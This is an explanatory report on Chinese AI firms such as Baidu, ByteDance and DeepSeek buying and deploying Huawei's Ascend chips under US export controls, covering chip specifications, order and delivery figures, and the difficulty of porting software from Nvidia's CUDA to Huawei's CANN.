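# Chinese AI companies' adoption of Huawei's Ascend chips: Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and others

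## Huawei's Ascend chips and why Chinese AI companies considered them

Ascend is a family of artificial intelligence (AI) chips for data centres, designed by the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company Huawei. Since 2023, Chinese technology companies have bought Ascend chips mainly as a substitute for those of the American company Nvidia, because US export controls have kept Nvidia's best products out of China. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips. Ascend chips need different software and are slower than Nvidia's current ones, so few buyers with a free choice would have started with them. But the supply of Nvidia chips shrank and became hard to predict, which made it difficult to plan data centres years ahead.

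### Training and inference

Training produces a model from data and runs for weeks across many linked chips. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

In a large training run, each chip handles a share of the data or a part of the model, and at every step the chips must exchange results before any can continue. Slow links leave fast chips idle. The research group Epoch AI wrote in a 2026 report on Huawei that a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale the chips spend more of their time waiting for data. A breakdown is worse, because the whole run may have to stop and resume from its last saved state. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose one roughly every four hours.

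Inference tolerates chip failures better than training does, because an operator can spread requests over many small groups of chips and, when one group fails, send its requests to another. A company can therefore use an unfamiliar chip to answer users long before it would risk a training run on it.

Inference has two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip must read the model's weights again, along with stored data about the text so far. Prefill therefore depends mostly on computing speed, while decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor.

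### The chips

Huawei released the first Ascend 910, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in 2019. In 2020 US rules cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories. SMIC made the redesigned 910B in mainland China. The 910B first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET thinks Huawei probably didn't market it to outsiders before early 2023.

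The table gives peak speeds in teraflops (TFLOPS), or trillions of calculations a second. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are number formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 910B and A100 figures and the H100's speed come from CSET. The 910C's speed is calculated by doubling that of the best 910B. All other figures come from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Date | Peak speed | Memory | Bandwidth | Nearest Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
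| 910B | Documented October 2022, sold from about 2023 | Up to 400 TFLOPS (FP16) | Up to 64 GB | Up to 1.6 TB/s | A100 of 2020: 312 TFLOPS (FP16) |
| 910C | Huawei's top AI chip in 2025 | About 800 TFLOPS (FP16) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | H100 of 2022: 989.5 TFLOPS (FP16) |
| 950PR | Mass production from early 2026 | 1,000 TFLOPS (FP8), 2,000 (FP4) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | H100, at about half its arithmetic speed and well under its bandwidth |
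| 950DT | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 | 1,000 TFLOPS (FP8), 2,000 (FP4) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | H100, at about half its arithmetic speed and similar bandwidth |

These are peak figures, and some of them make the chip look better than it is. Huawei sold at least four models under the name 910B, and the weakest has a peak of 280 TFLOPS, with half the memory and bandwidth. CSET also traced a quarter of the advertised gain over the original 910 to a change in which operations Huawei counted.

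The 910C packages two 910B-class dies (pieces of silicon) together. The 950 also has two, but Huawei shrank each from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because smaller dies waste less silicon on SMIC's less mature production lines. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the 950's 1,000 TFLOPS at FP8 correspond to about 500 at FP16, which is less than a 910C delivers with both dies at full speed. The 950's advantages are that it supports low-precision formats and can be made in China.

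The 950PR and 950DT share a compute die but use different memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and sits beside the processor, is scarce in China and limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. Huawei therefore gave the PR a cheaper, slower memory and aimed it at prefill, keeping the HBM for the DT. The slower memory limits the PR's decode speed. If a model has 100 GB of weights and reads all of them for every token, a 950PR can read them 16 times a second, so it can generate a single answer at no more than 16 tokens a second. The limit is 32 on a 910C and 40 on a 950DT.

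The gap is larger with Nvidia's current products. Epoch AI lists 2,000 TFLOPS at FP4 for the 950 and 13,500 for Nvidia's B300, which is 6.75 times as much. The gap narrows when price is included. Assuming a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much compute per dollar, and the two chips are equal on bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also compensates by linking more chips. Its 2025 CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 chips. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best.

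### CUDA and CANN

CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, released in 2007. An AI chip performs thousands of small calculations at once, and it relies on routines called kernels to divide a job, such as multiplying two matrices, among its processing units. CUDA provides tools for writing kernels, along with large libraries of ready-made, finely tuned ones. Most AI developers never use CUDA directly. They write in Python with a framework such as PyTorch, as McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, and CUDA turns their instructions into work for an Nvidia chip. Huawei's equivalent for Ascend chips is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks, which it has been developing since at least 2019.

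A compiled CUDA kernel consists of instructions for Nvidia's processors, which an Ascend chip cannot execute. Recompiling the source code does not solve this, because programmers tuned it to Nvidia's processing units and memory. Each core of a 910B instead combines one matrix unit with two vector units and has a different memory layout. Code that stays within PyTorch is easier to move, because Huawei's adapter, torch_npu, passes PyTorch's operations to CANN. This works as long as CANN has a good counterpart for each operation. If a company has written its own CUDA kernels for speed, its engineers must rewrite them. The adapter is also outside PyTorch's main code, whose maintainers do not automatically test their changes against it, and developers have complained that CANN is unstable.

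### What US rules let Chinese companies buy

The US government first restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in August 2022 and wrote the limits into general export rules that October. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, cut-down versions for China. In October 2023 the government extended the controls to those chips and many other products, according to longform.social's summary of Nvidia's annual report. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the limits.

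That lasted until 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a licence. The concern was that the chip's fast connections could make it useful in a supercomputer, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended that month, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. The government reversed course about three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, but H20 sales to China did not recover. Nvidia's next annual report listed about $60 million in revenue under the new H20 licences.

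In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had previously presumed it would refuse such licences. It now reviews them case by case for chips with memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s and "total processing performance" under 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly peak speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits, which puts different number formats on one scale. The H200 comes to about 15,800, the same as the H100, compared with 8,000 for a 950 and 6,400 for the best 910B. Chinese buyers were therefore being offered roughly twice the computing speed of Huawei's newest chip, on hardware that already ran their software. But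 the conditions were heavy, since shipments to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen whoever uses them remotely.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived by July 2026, when a US Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the chips also needed Beijing's approval. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but required most of each company's US-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland.

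Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

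Renting Nvidia chips abroad became harder in the same week. New US rules require overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and add licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The B300 remains barred. Chinese companies can still order the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card, but demand far exceeds planned production (Reuters, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026).

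### The buyers

- Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, sells cloud computing and develops the Ernie models. CSET names it, with Tencent and iFlytek, as a purchaser of the 910B.
- ByteDance owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot.
- Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and has large games and cloud businesses.
- Alibaba combines online retail with a major cloud business and publishes the Qwen models.
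- DeepSeek is a model developer that trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips. A smaller version of R1 later ran on Ascend.
- iFlytek specialises in speech recognition and language models, and has itself been under US trade restrictions since 2019.
- State-owned firms, such as the telephone operators and banks, answer to the government that wants Chinese chips in use.

### How the evidence is made

Almost none of these companies disclose what they buy from Huawei. US officials have warned that even using Ascend chips may breach American export rules, which gives buyers good reason not to disclose their purchases. Most figures come from news agencies citing unnamed sources, and the companies usually decline to comment. These sources may know one contract well and the rest only by hearsay. Some work for suppliers, which benefit when demand appears strong.

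Like most reports on Ascend, the Reuters report on Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 relies on sources describing orders. Two people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million cards. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for. For three million cards, that would be 150,000 to 300,000. Buyers who expect rationing have a motive to ask for more than they need, so a large order may be a poor guide even to how many cards they want.

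An order is the number of chips a company asks for, and a delivery is the number it receives. Deployment means the chips are doing useful work, which can begin months after delivery because engineers have to install servers and adapt software. These numbers can differ widely. ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed up to 100,000 H200 chips, but AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Deployment is the hardest stage to see from outside, because a company can own Ascend chips that it isn't using, or use Ascend chips without owning any by renting the 910B through Huawei's cloud service.

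## What was ordered and what was delivered, 2023 to 2026

### Baidu's trial order

In August 2023 Baidu ordered 1,600 of Huawei's 910B chips for 200 servers. Two people who knew about the deal described it to Reuters that November (carried by The Hans India as *Baidu placed AI chip order from Huawei in shift away from Nvidia*, 2023). One gave the quantity and said Huawei had delivered more than 60 per cent, about 1,000 chips, by October. The other put the order's value at about 450 million yuan ($62 million) and said the remaining chips were due by the end of the year. Baidu and Huawei did not respond to Reuters.

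On those figures, Baidu paid about 281,000 yuan ($38,600) per chip, or 2.25 million yuan ($309,000) per server. The chip alone probably cost less, because the total may have included the rest of each server, such as ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Reuters did not say what the total covered. The cards Huawei released in 2026 cost about a quarter of that per-chip price, or less.

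The first source said Baidu wanted to prepare for a time when it could no longer buy from Nvidia. Baidu had trained its Ernie model mainly on Nvidia's A100, and it also had its own line of chips, called Kunlun. According to Huawei's website, Baidu and Huawei had worked since 2020 on making Baidu's AI platform run on Huawei hardware. An order of 1,600 chips was tiny compared with what China's largest technology companies bought from Nvidia, but it was enough to test the platform on Huawei chips in real servers.

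### ByteDance's 100,000 chips

ByteDance's order the following year was more than 60 times as large. One person told Reuters that the company had ordered more than 100,000 910Bs in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 as of July (*ByteDance plans new AI model trained with Huawei chips, sources say*, 30 September 2024). Reuters did not give a price for the order. At that pace of delivery, ByteDance would have had at most about 60,000 chips by December.

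Four people said ByteDance already used the 910B, mainly for inference. Three of them said it also planned to train a new language model primarily on these chips, though one expected the model to be less powerful than the one behind Doubao. Two said there was no timetable, because the chips were scarce and slower than the ones Nvidia could still sell in China. A ByteDance spokesman, Michael Hughes, denied the plan: "The entire premise here is wrong. No new model is being developed." Hughes did not mention the chip order in the remarks Reuters quoted.

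ByteDance was by then one of Huawei's largest AI chip customers, but it bought almost no Ascend chips in 2025, according to TechNode, which cited the Chinese outlet Icsmart. That is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's earlier order, since Huawei still had more than 70,000 of those chips to deliver in July 2024. Huawei may have delivered the rest before the end of 2024, ByteDance may have cancelled some of the order, or Icsmart's sources may have counted only new orders.

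ByteDance and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20s in the first three months of 2025, Qianer Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. ByteDance alone spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post.

ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, TechNode reported. The first batch was worth tens of billions of yuan, and deliveries were due to start soon. Icsmart's sources said ByteDance was buying the chips because losing the H20 in April 2025 had left it short of computing power, and because use of Doubao and its cloud business, Volcano Engine, was growing fast. But Tom's Hardware put ByteDance's planned spending on Nvidia's H200 in 2026 at 100 billion yuan, about two and a half times its Ascend budget.

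### Orders for the 950PR

Huawei sent customers samples of the 950PR in January 2026. Two people told Reuters that the tests went well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to place orders (*Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders*, 27 March 2026). Huawei had struggled to sell the earlier 910C to large private technology companies. The sources said the 950PR was only slightly faster than the 910C in raw computing power, but responded more quickly and worked better with software written for Nvidia's CUDA. The buyers wanted it for inference.

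The same sources said Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, with mass production beginning in April and full-scale shipments in the second half. They put the price at around 50,000 yuan ($6,900) a card, or around 70,000 yuan (about $9,700) for a version with faster high-bandwidth memory. The RTX PRO 5500 cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered from Nvidia in October cost about $11,400 each, according to *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

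In March these were still plans. Hong Kong's public broadcaster ran the Reuters story under the headline *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (RTHK, 2026), and a photo caption described the orders as received. But according to the article itself, ByteDance and Alibaba were only planning to buy.

Demand rose again in late April, when DeepSeek released V4, a model it had adapted to Ascend chips. Three people told Reuters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had all contacted Huawei about new orders for the 950, as had smaller cloud companies and businesses that rent out AI chips, according to Capacity's summary of the story, *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*, which draws on the Financial Times, says all three companies had already placed large orders. It also treats ByteDance's $5.6 billion as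 a commitment, although it was first reported as a plan. Neither article gives chip numbers for Tencent or Alibaba.

### What 40 billion yuan would buy

40 billion yuan buys about 570,000 cards at 70,000 yuan each, or 800,000 at 50,000 yuan each. The higher figure exceeds the 750,000 950PRs Huawei planned to ship to all its customers that year, so ByteDance, which was not the only customer, could hardly have received that many.

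These numbers are an upper bound on what a budget of that size could buy. ByteDance also needs servers, networking and cooling, and if its budget covers complete systems, much of the money goes on this other equipment. At the 281,000 yuan per chip that Baidu paid in 2023, 40 billion yuan would buy only about 142,000 chips. Some of the money may also go on other Ascend models, such as the 910C or the 950DT. Prices had risen by roughly 20 per cent by the time of The Deep Dive's article, which would reduce the range to about 480,000 to 670,000 cards.

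By May 2026, ByteDance had raised its preliminary capital investment plan for the year by at least 25 per cent, to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), and had set aside a larger share for Chinese chips, according to two people cited in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). The Ascend plan would be about a fifth of that total. Later that month, the company was discussing spending as much as $70 billion, according to *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (Bloomberg, 2026).

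Some of the money ByteDance spends on Chinese chips will go to companies other than Huawei. According to two sources cited in Howard Liu's *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?* (2026), ByteDance had bought tens of thousands of AI processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Shanghai company, and was talking to other suppliers.

### DeepSeek's 160,000 950DTs

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. The chips would fill only part of the site, which DeepSeek wants to expand to gigawatt scale, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them, though Huawei designed and promoted them for training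 too.

Bloomberg's sources expected DeepSeek's order to take more than a year to fill, because Huawei must also supply other customers and wants to export small quantities, according to a Ukrainian translation of the report, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026). One source said shortages of parts such as advanced memory would limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026.

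Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and DeepSeek's order equals half of that estimate. But Huawei planned the chip for the fourth quarter, and most of DeepSeek's order will probably arrive in 2027.

The price is uncertain. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese article, gives an estimated value of $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip. Epoch AI assumed about $20,000 a chip. Both per-chip prices are well above the roughly $9,700 that Reuters' sources gave in March for a card with high-bandwidth memory. That card may not have been the 950DT, but if it was, DeepSeek's chips would cost about $1.5 billion.

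### Chips in use

Most public evidence of working Ascend chips comes from Huawei. In September 2026 the company announced that more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes were in place and that customers had begun commercial use of Ascend 950 supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of chips linked fast enough to work as one machine. If each of the 1,000 were a full CloudMatrix 384, they would contain about 384,000 chips, but some may be smaller or partly idle.

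Huawei also rents out its newest chips through its cloud business. It scheduled an Ascend 950 service for 30 September in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). It opened the service to customers abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

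The first 950DT cluster began operating in mid-November in a coastal city in southern China, according to a South China Morning Post story summarised in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei and several other Chinese companies built it for overseas customers at a cost of 1 billion yuan ($150 million). At 70,000 yuan per chip, that would buy at most about 14,000 chips, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's order.

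Far less is public about who uses the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025. ByteDance bought almost none that year, and other large private companies were reluctant to buy many 910Cs. Most of the chips must therefore have gone to other buyers or to Huawei's own cloud, or stayed in stock. State-owned firms are the most likely buyers, since Beijing was already urging them to replace foreign technology in 2023, but this is inferred from what the private companies did not buy. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Baidu* reports that iFlytek has worked closely with Huawei and launched a joint programme with it in August 2023, but such partnerships are weak evidence of how many chips a company uses.

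### Production and the memory behind it

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It based this estimate on the memory Huawei could obtain, since each Ascend model depends on a different supply.

| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, possibly from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT |
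| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM that Huawei stockpiled by the end of 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese manufacturers CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Nearly 30 per cent of the total are 910Cs made with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's output of chips with fast memory will depend on smuggling and on how quickly CXMT and XMC can expand.

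The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. This matches Epoch AI's estimate, but half of that estimate, the 750,000 950PRs, is a company target taken from a press report of Huawei's plans. If Huawei misses that target, both numbers will be too high.

Like memory, substrates, the thin layered boards that connect a chip's silicon to the rest of the server, are in short supply. In September, Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, was competing for substrates with ByteDance and others, according to supply chain sources in Wang's *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (2026). ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030, two and a half times its 2026 Ascend budget.

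Counting units also overstates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips worldwide in 2026, about four times Huawei's output. Based on peak speed, it estimates that Huawei's chips are equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. On that measure, Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

### Revenue and market share

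Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by 60 per cent to about $12 billion in 2026, according to the Financial Times report that The Deep Dive summarised. That implies revenue of about $7.5 billion in 2025. The forecast is based on orders, so it depends on Huawei delivering the chips.

Huawei's forecast revenue of $12 billion from 1.5 million chips works out to $8,000 a chip. That fits the prices Reuters reported in March but is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for a 950DT. At $20,000 each, 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion. The 750,000 950PRs would bring in another $5.2 billion, leaving only $400 million for 430,000 910Cs, or less than $1,000 each. Either the 950DT is cheaper than Epoch AI assumed, Huawei will not sell everything it makes in 2026, or its revenue will exceed the forecast.

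The research firm Bernstein forecast that Huawei could take more than 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026, with Nvidia falling to about 8 per cent, according to Huxiu's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026). The forecast for Nvidia now looks too low. If these are shares of revenue and Huawei's $12 billion is half the market, 8 per cent would be $1.9 billion for the whole year. Nvidia's H200-generation sales to China were $2.4 billion in a single quarter.

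Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, said in September that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect and relied on the data it had. Xu's claim is plausible, since Ascend's $12 billion a year averages $3 billion a quarter, more than Nvidia's $2.4 billion. But he conceded that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand in China, so its sales partly reflect how many it can produce.

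Sales figures for China also exclude the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to a Financial Times report cited by Huxiu, Tencent has agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced AI chips in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle for five years, in a deal worth about $7 billion.

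## Moving models from Nvidia's software to Huawei's

Once Ascend servers arrive, the customer's engineers have to get models that run on Nvidia chips working on Huawei's. *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*, a 2025 Tom's Hardware article, put the disruption from such a switch at about three months. The actual time depends on how much of the customer's code stays within PyTorch and whether the chips are for inference or training.

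### What the engineers do

Engineers first install the torch_npu adapter and direct their PyTorch program to the Ascend chips. A simple model may work straight away. But a new PyTorch release can break the adapter, and third-party libraries written for CUDA may not work at all, according to McMahon.

Next, the engineers deal with operations that CANN lacks or runs slowly. They can build a missing operation from several simpler ones, but then the chip has to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. A new kernel that does everything in one pass runs faster, but writing it requires a programmer who knows Ascend's processing units well.

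*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes how much work moving a model can involve. Yu, a researcher in Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash model on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips, one to grade other models' answers and one to answer questions about images. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, a plugin that adapts the popular inference program vLLM to Huawei's chips. The plugin's developers had not tested some combinations of features that are routine on Nvidia's CUDA, and these often caused a crash.

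The engineers must then check that the model still gives the right results. Results from two makes of chip rarely match to the last digit, because computers round as they add and different chips add numbers in a different order. In FP16, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but does not remove them. Engineers therefore check that results match within a tolerance, then compare scores on standard tests. Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's chairman, said the company needed extra time to migrate to Huawei's platform and verify its algorithms again, according to Caixin Global (2024).

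Some errors are easy to miss because the model keeps running. V4 Flash carries several parallel streams of data from layer to layer. In Yu's setup, the plugin merged these streams when passing them from one group of chips to the next, which made them identical and the model's output wrong. After the repairs, the image version scored 57.8 per cent on MMMU, a test of questions about images, which was at least as high as the reference version's score.

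Spreading the model over many chips causes further problems. Yu's image model needed about 540 GB of memory, but each chip had 64 GB and no more than eight could share a layer, for a total of 512 GB. Yu therefore divided the layers between two groups of eight chips (pipeline parallelism). This exposed several bugs, because the plugin's reference setup had used only one group. Yu also had to turn off two features that speed up processing across chips, because they did not work with image input.

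Yu's program also crashed sometimes under sustained load because of low-level faults in the chips' processing cores. Yu recommends handling fewer requests at once and using a watchdog program to restart the service automatically. These observations come from a single server, and the image model was an unusual combination of parts, so a typical customer may need fewer than twelve changes.

### Why inference is easier to move

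Inference only runs the model forwards, from prompt to answer. Training also runs backwards through the model to work out how each weight should change, then updates the weights. Training therefore needs many more kernels, and each has to be correct and fast.

Errors also do more damage in training than in inference. A small numerical error during training changes the weights, which every later step builds on, whereas during inference it affects one answer. Engineers may not notice a training error until days later, when the model stops improving. Labs also keep changing their training code to try out new ideas, so they have to keep porting it, while a finished model stays the same.

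A customer can also move a finished model without moving the software that trained it. ONNX, an open file format for AI models, lets a developer train a model on Nvidia chips, export it and run it on Ascend. Huawei maintains a version of the ONNX software for its chips. But some PyTorch operations do not export cleanly, so McMahon expects some rewriting even with ONNX.

A ported model may still run more slowly than the chip's specifications suggest. The 910C's peak arithmetic speed is about 80 per cent of an H100's, but DeepSeek engineers reportedly said that it reached at most 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance, and might do better with further work on CANN.

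### Complaints about CANN

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were increasingly using Ascend chips for inference but found them far behind Nvidia's for training. Industry insiders blamed instability, Huawei's CANN software and slow links between chips. One engineer briefed on Baidu's use of the chips said they crashed frequently, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *Huawei's bug-ridden software hampers China's efforts to replace Nvidia in AI*.

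A Huawei researcher told the newspaper that CANN made Ascend "difficult and unstable to use". Poor documentation made random errors hard to trace, and skilled developers had to read the source code to find the cause. This is stronger evidence than a customer's complaint, because the researcher had access to Huawei's own experts and no obvious reason to make the product look bad.

In 2025, McMahon collected similar accounts from developers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In February that year, an intern who had spent six months working on 910Bs called the experience "a road full of pitfalls". The intern's company was short of computing power and gave its interns only Ascend chips. Solutions were hard to find online, and some problems required help from Huawei's engineers. One commenter did not expect CANN to be mature and easy to use until 2027.

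People are more likely to post about a chip that fails than one that works, so these posts cannot be used to estimate how common the problems were, but they show why each took so long to solve. A CUDA programmer can usually find someone who has had the same error before. When McMahon compared the two companies' developer forums, Nvidia's had several discussions from the previous few days, while the newest posts on Huawei's CANN pages were from January 2025.

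### Huawei's engineers on site

Huawei responded by sending engineers to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help move their training code from CUDA to CANN. It also set up an online portal where developers could suggest improvements to the software, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Complaints Mount" Huawei AI Chip... Can It Become an 'NVIDIA Alternative'?*, which summarises the Financial Times report.

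Huawei sends engineers to customers to help them switch from Nvidia's software, which a former Baidu employee called excellent customer service. Tilly Zhang, an analyst at the consulting firm Gavekal, saw Huawei's large engineering team as an advantage over Nvidia. More than half of Huawei's 207,000 employees work in research and development, including the engineers it sends to customers.

But customers may have needed the help to use the product at all. A Zhihu article from June 2024 said that Huawei had to optimise any public model before it would run on its platform, and that this was slow. By contrast, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that when it tested Nvidia's H100 and H200 for training, Nvidia assigned it a single engineer, and it hardly needed the help. In Capacity Media's *Huawei's Nvidia alternative AI chips face speed and stability issues*, Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su said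 Huawei's chips were not known for being user-friendly, but praised the company's support.

Nvidia did much the same after releasing CUDA, working directly with scientists to move their algorithms to its chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, later recalled, "We worked with each developer to write their algorithms". McMahon sees Huawei's approach as a repeat of this strategy. On that view, young platforms normally require a lot of help, and the work is worthwhile if it produces kernels and documentation that other customers can use.

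Nvidia's early customers gained enormous speed-ups because they were moving from ordinary processors, but Huawei's customers already have fast code on Nvidia chips, so even a successful port may only match their existing speed. Huawei would also struggle to extend on-site help beyond its largest buyers, since it cannot send a team of engineers to every small company.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2

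DeepSeek had built its software around Nvidia's CUDA when Chinese authorities reportedly persuaded it to train R2, the successor to R1, on Ascend 910-series chips. The company ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of Huawei's CANN software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference.

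The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Huawei had sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but that DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek's programmers were known for getting unusual performance out of Nvidia chips by working below the level of CUDA, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failure. Later that month, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training some models on Huawei chips but still using Nvidia's for its largest ones, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

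### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Ascend?

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. According to a 24 April story in 每日经济新闻, linked from its *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026), V4 already worked on Ascend and on chips from Cambricon, another Chinese maker. This adaptation was for running the model, but DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

The most direct evidence is in the model's weights. Training starts from random numbers, and the finished weights still contain traces of them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that Will DePue recovered these traces from V4 Flash and looked for hardware that would reproduce the starting values. They matched Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300, and DePue confirmed the match on a physical Blackwell chip. DeepSeek could in principle have created the starting values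 on one kind of chip and trained on another, but it would have had little reason to.

In June 2026, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Pre-training is the longest and most demanding stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of Nvidia chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched.

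Some of the confusion comes from work others did on V4 after its release. A Huawei-led team post-trained V4 Pro, the larger, 1.6-trillion-parameter version, on about 1,000 910Cs, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a finished base model, for example to make it follow instructions better, and takes much less computing than pre-training. The team updated all the model's weights, which is harder than the common shortcut of training a small add-on. A July paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), also describes post-training V4 models this way on Ascend. Both reports show that Ascend can handle the backward calculations for a very large model, but not that it can handle months of pre-training.

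### DeepSeek's tools for Ascend

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released a set of free programming tools for Ascend. Each matches a tool it had already published for Nvidia chips, and together they cover much of the rewriting that a port requires:

- TileLang is a language for writing kernels that DeepSeek considers simpler than CUDA. The new version translates it into instructions for Ascend.
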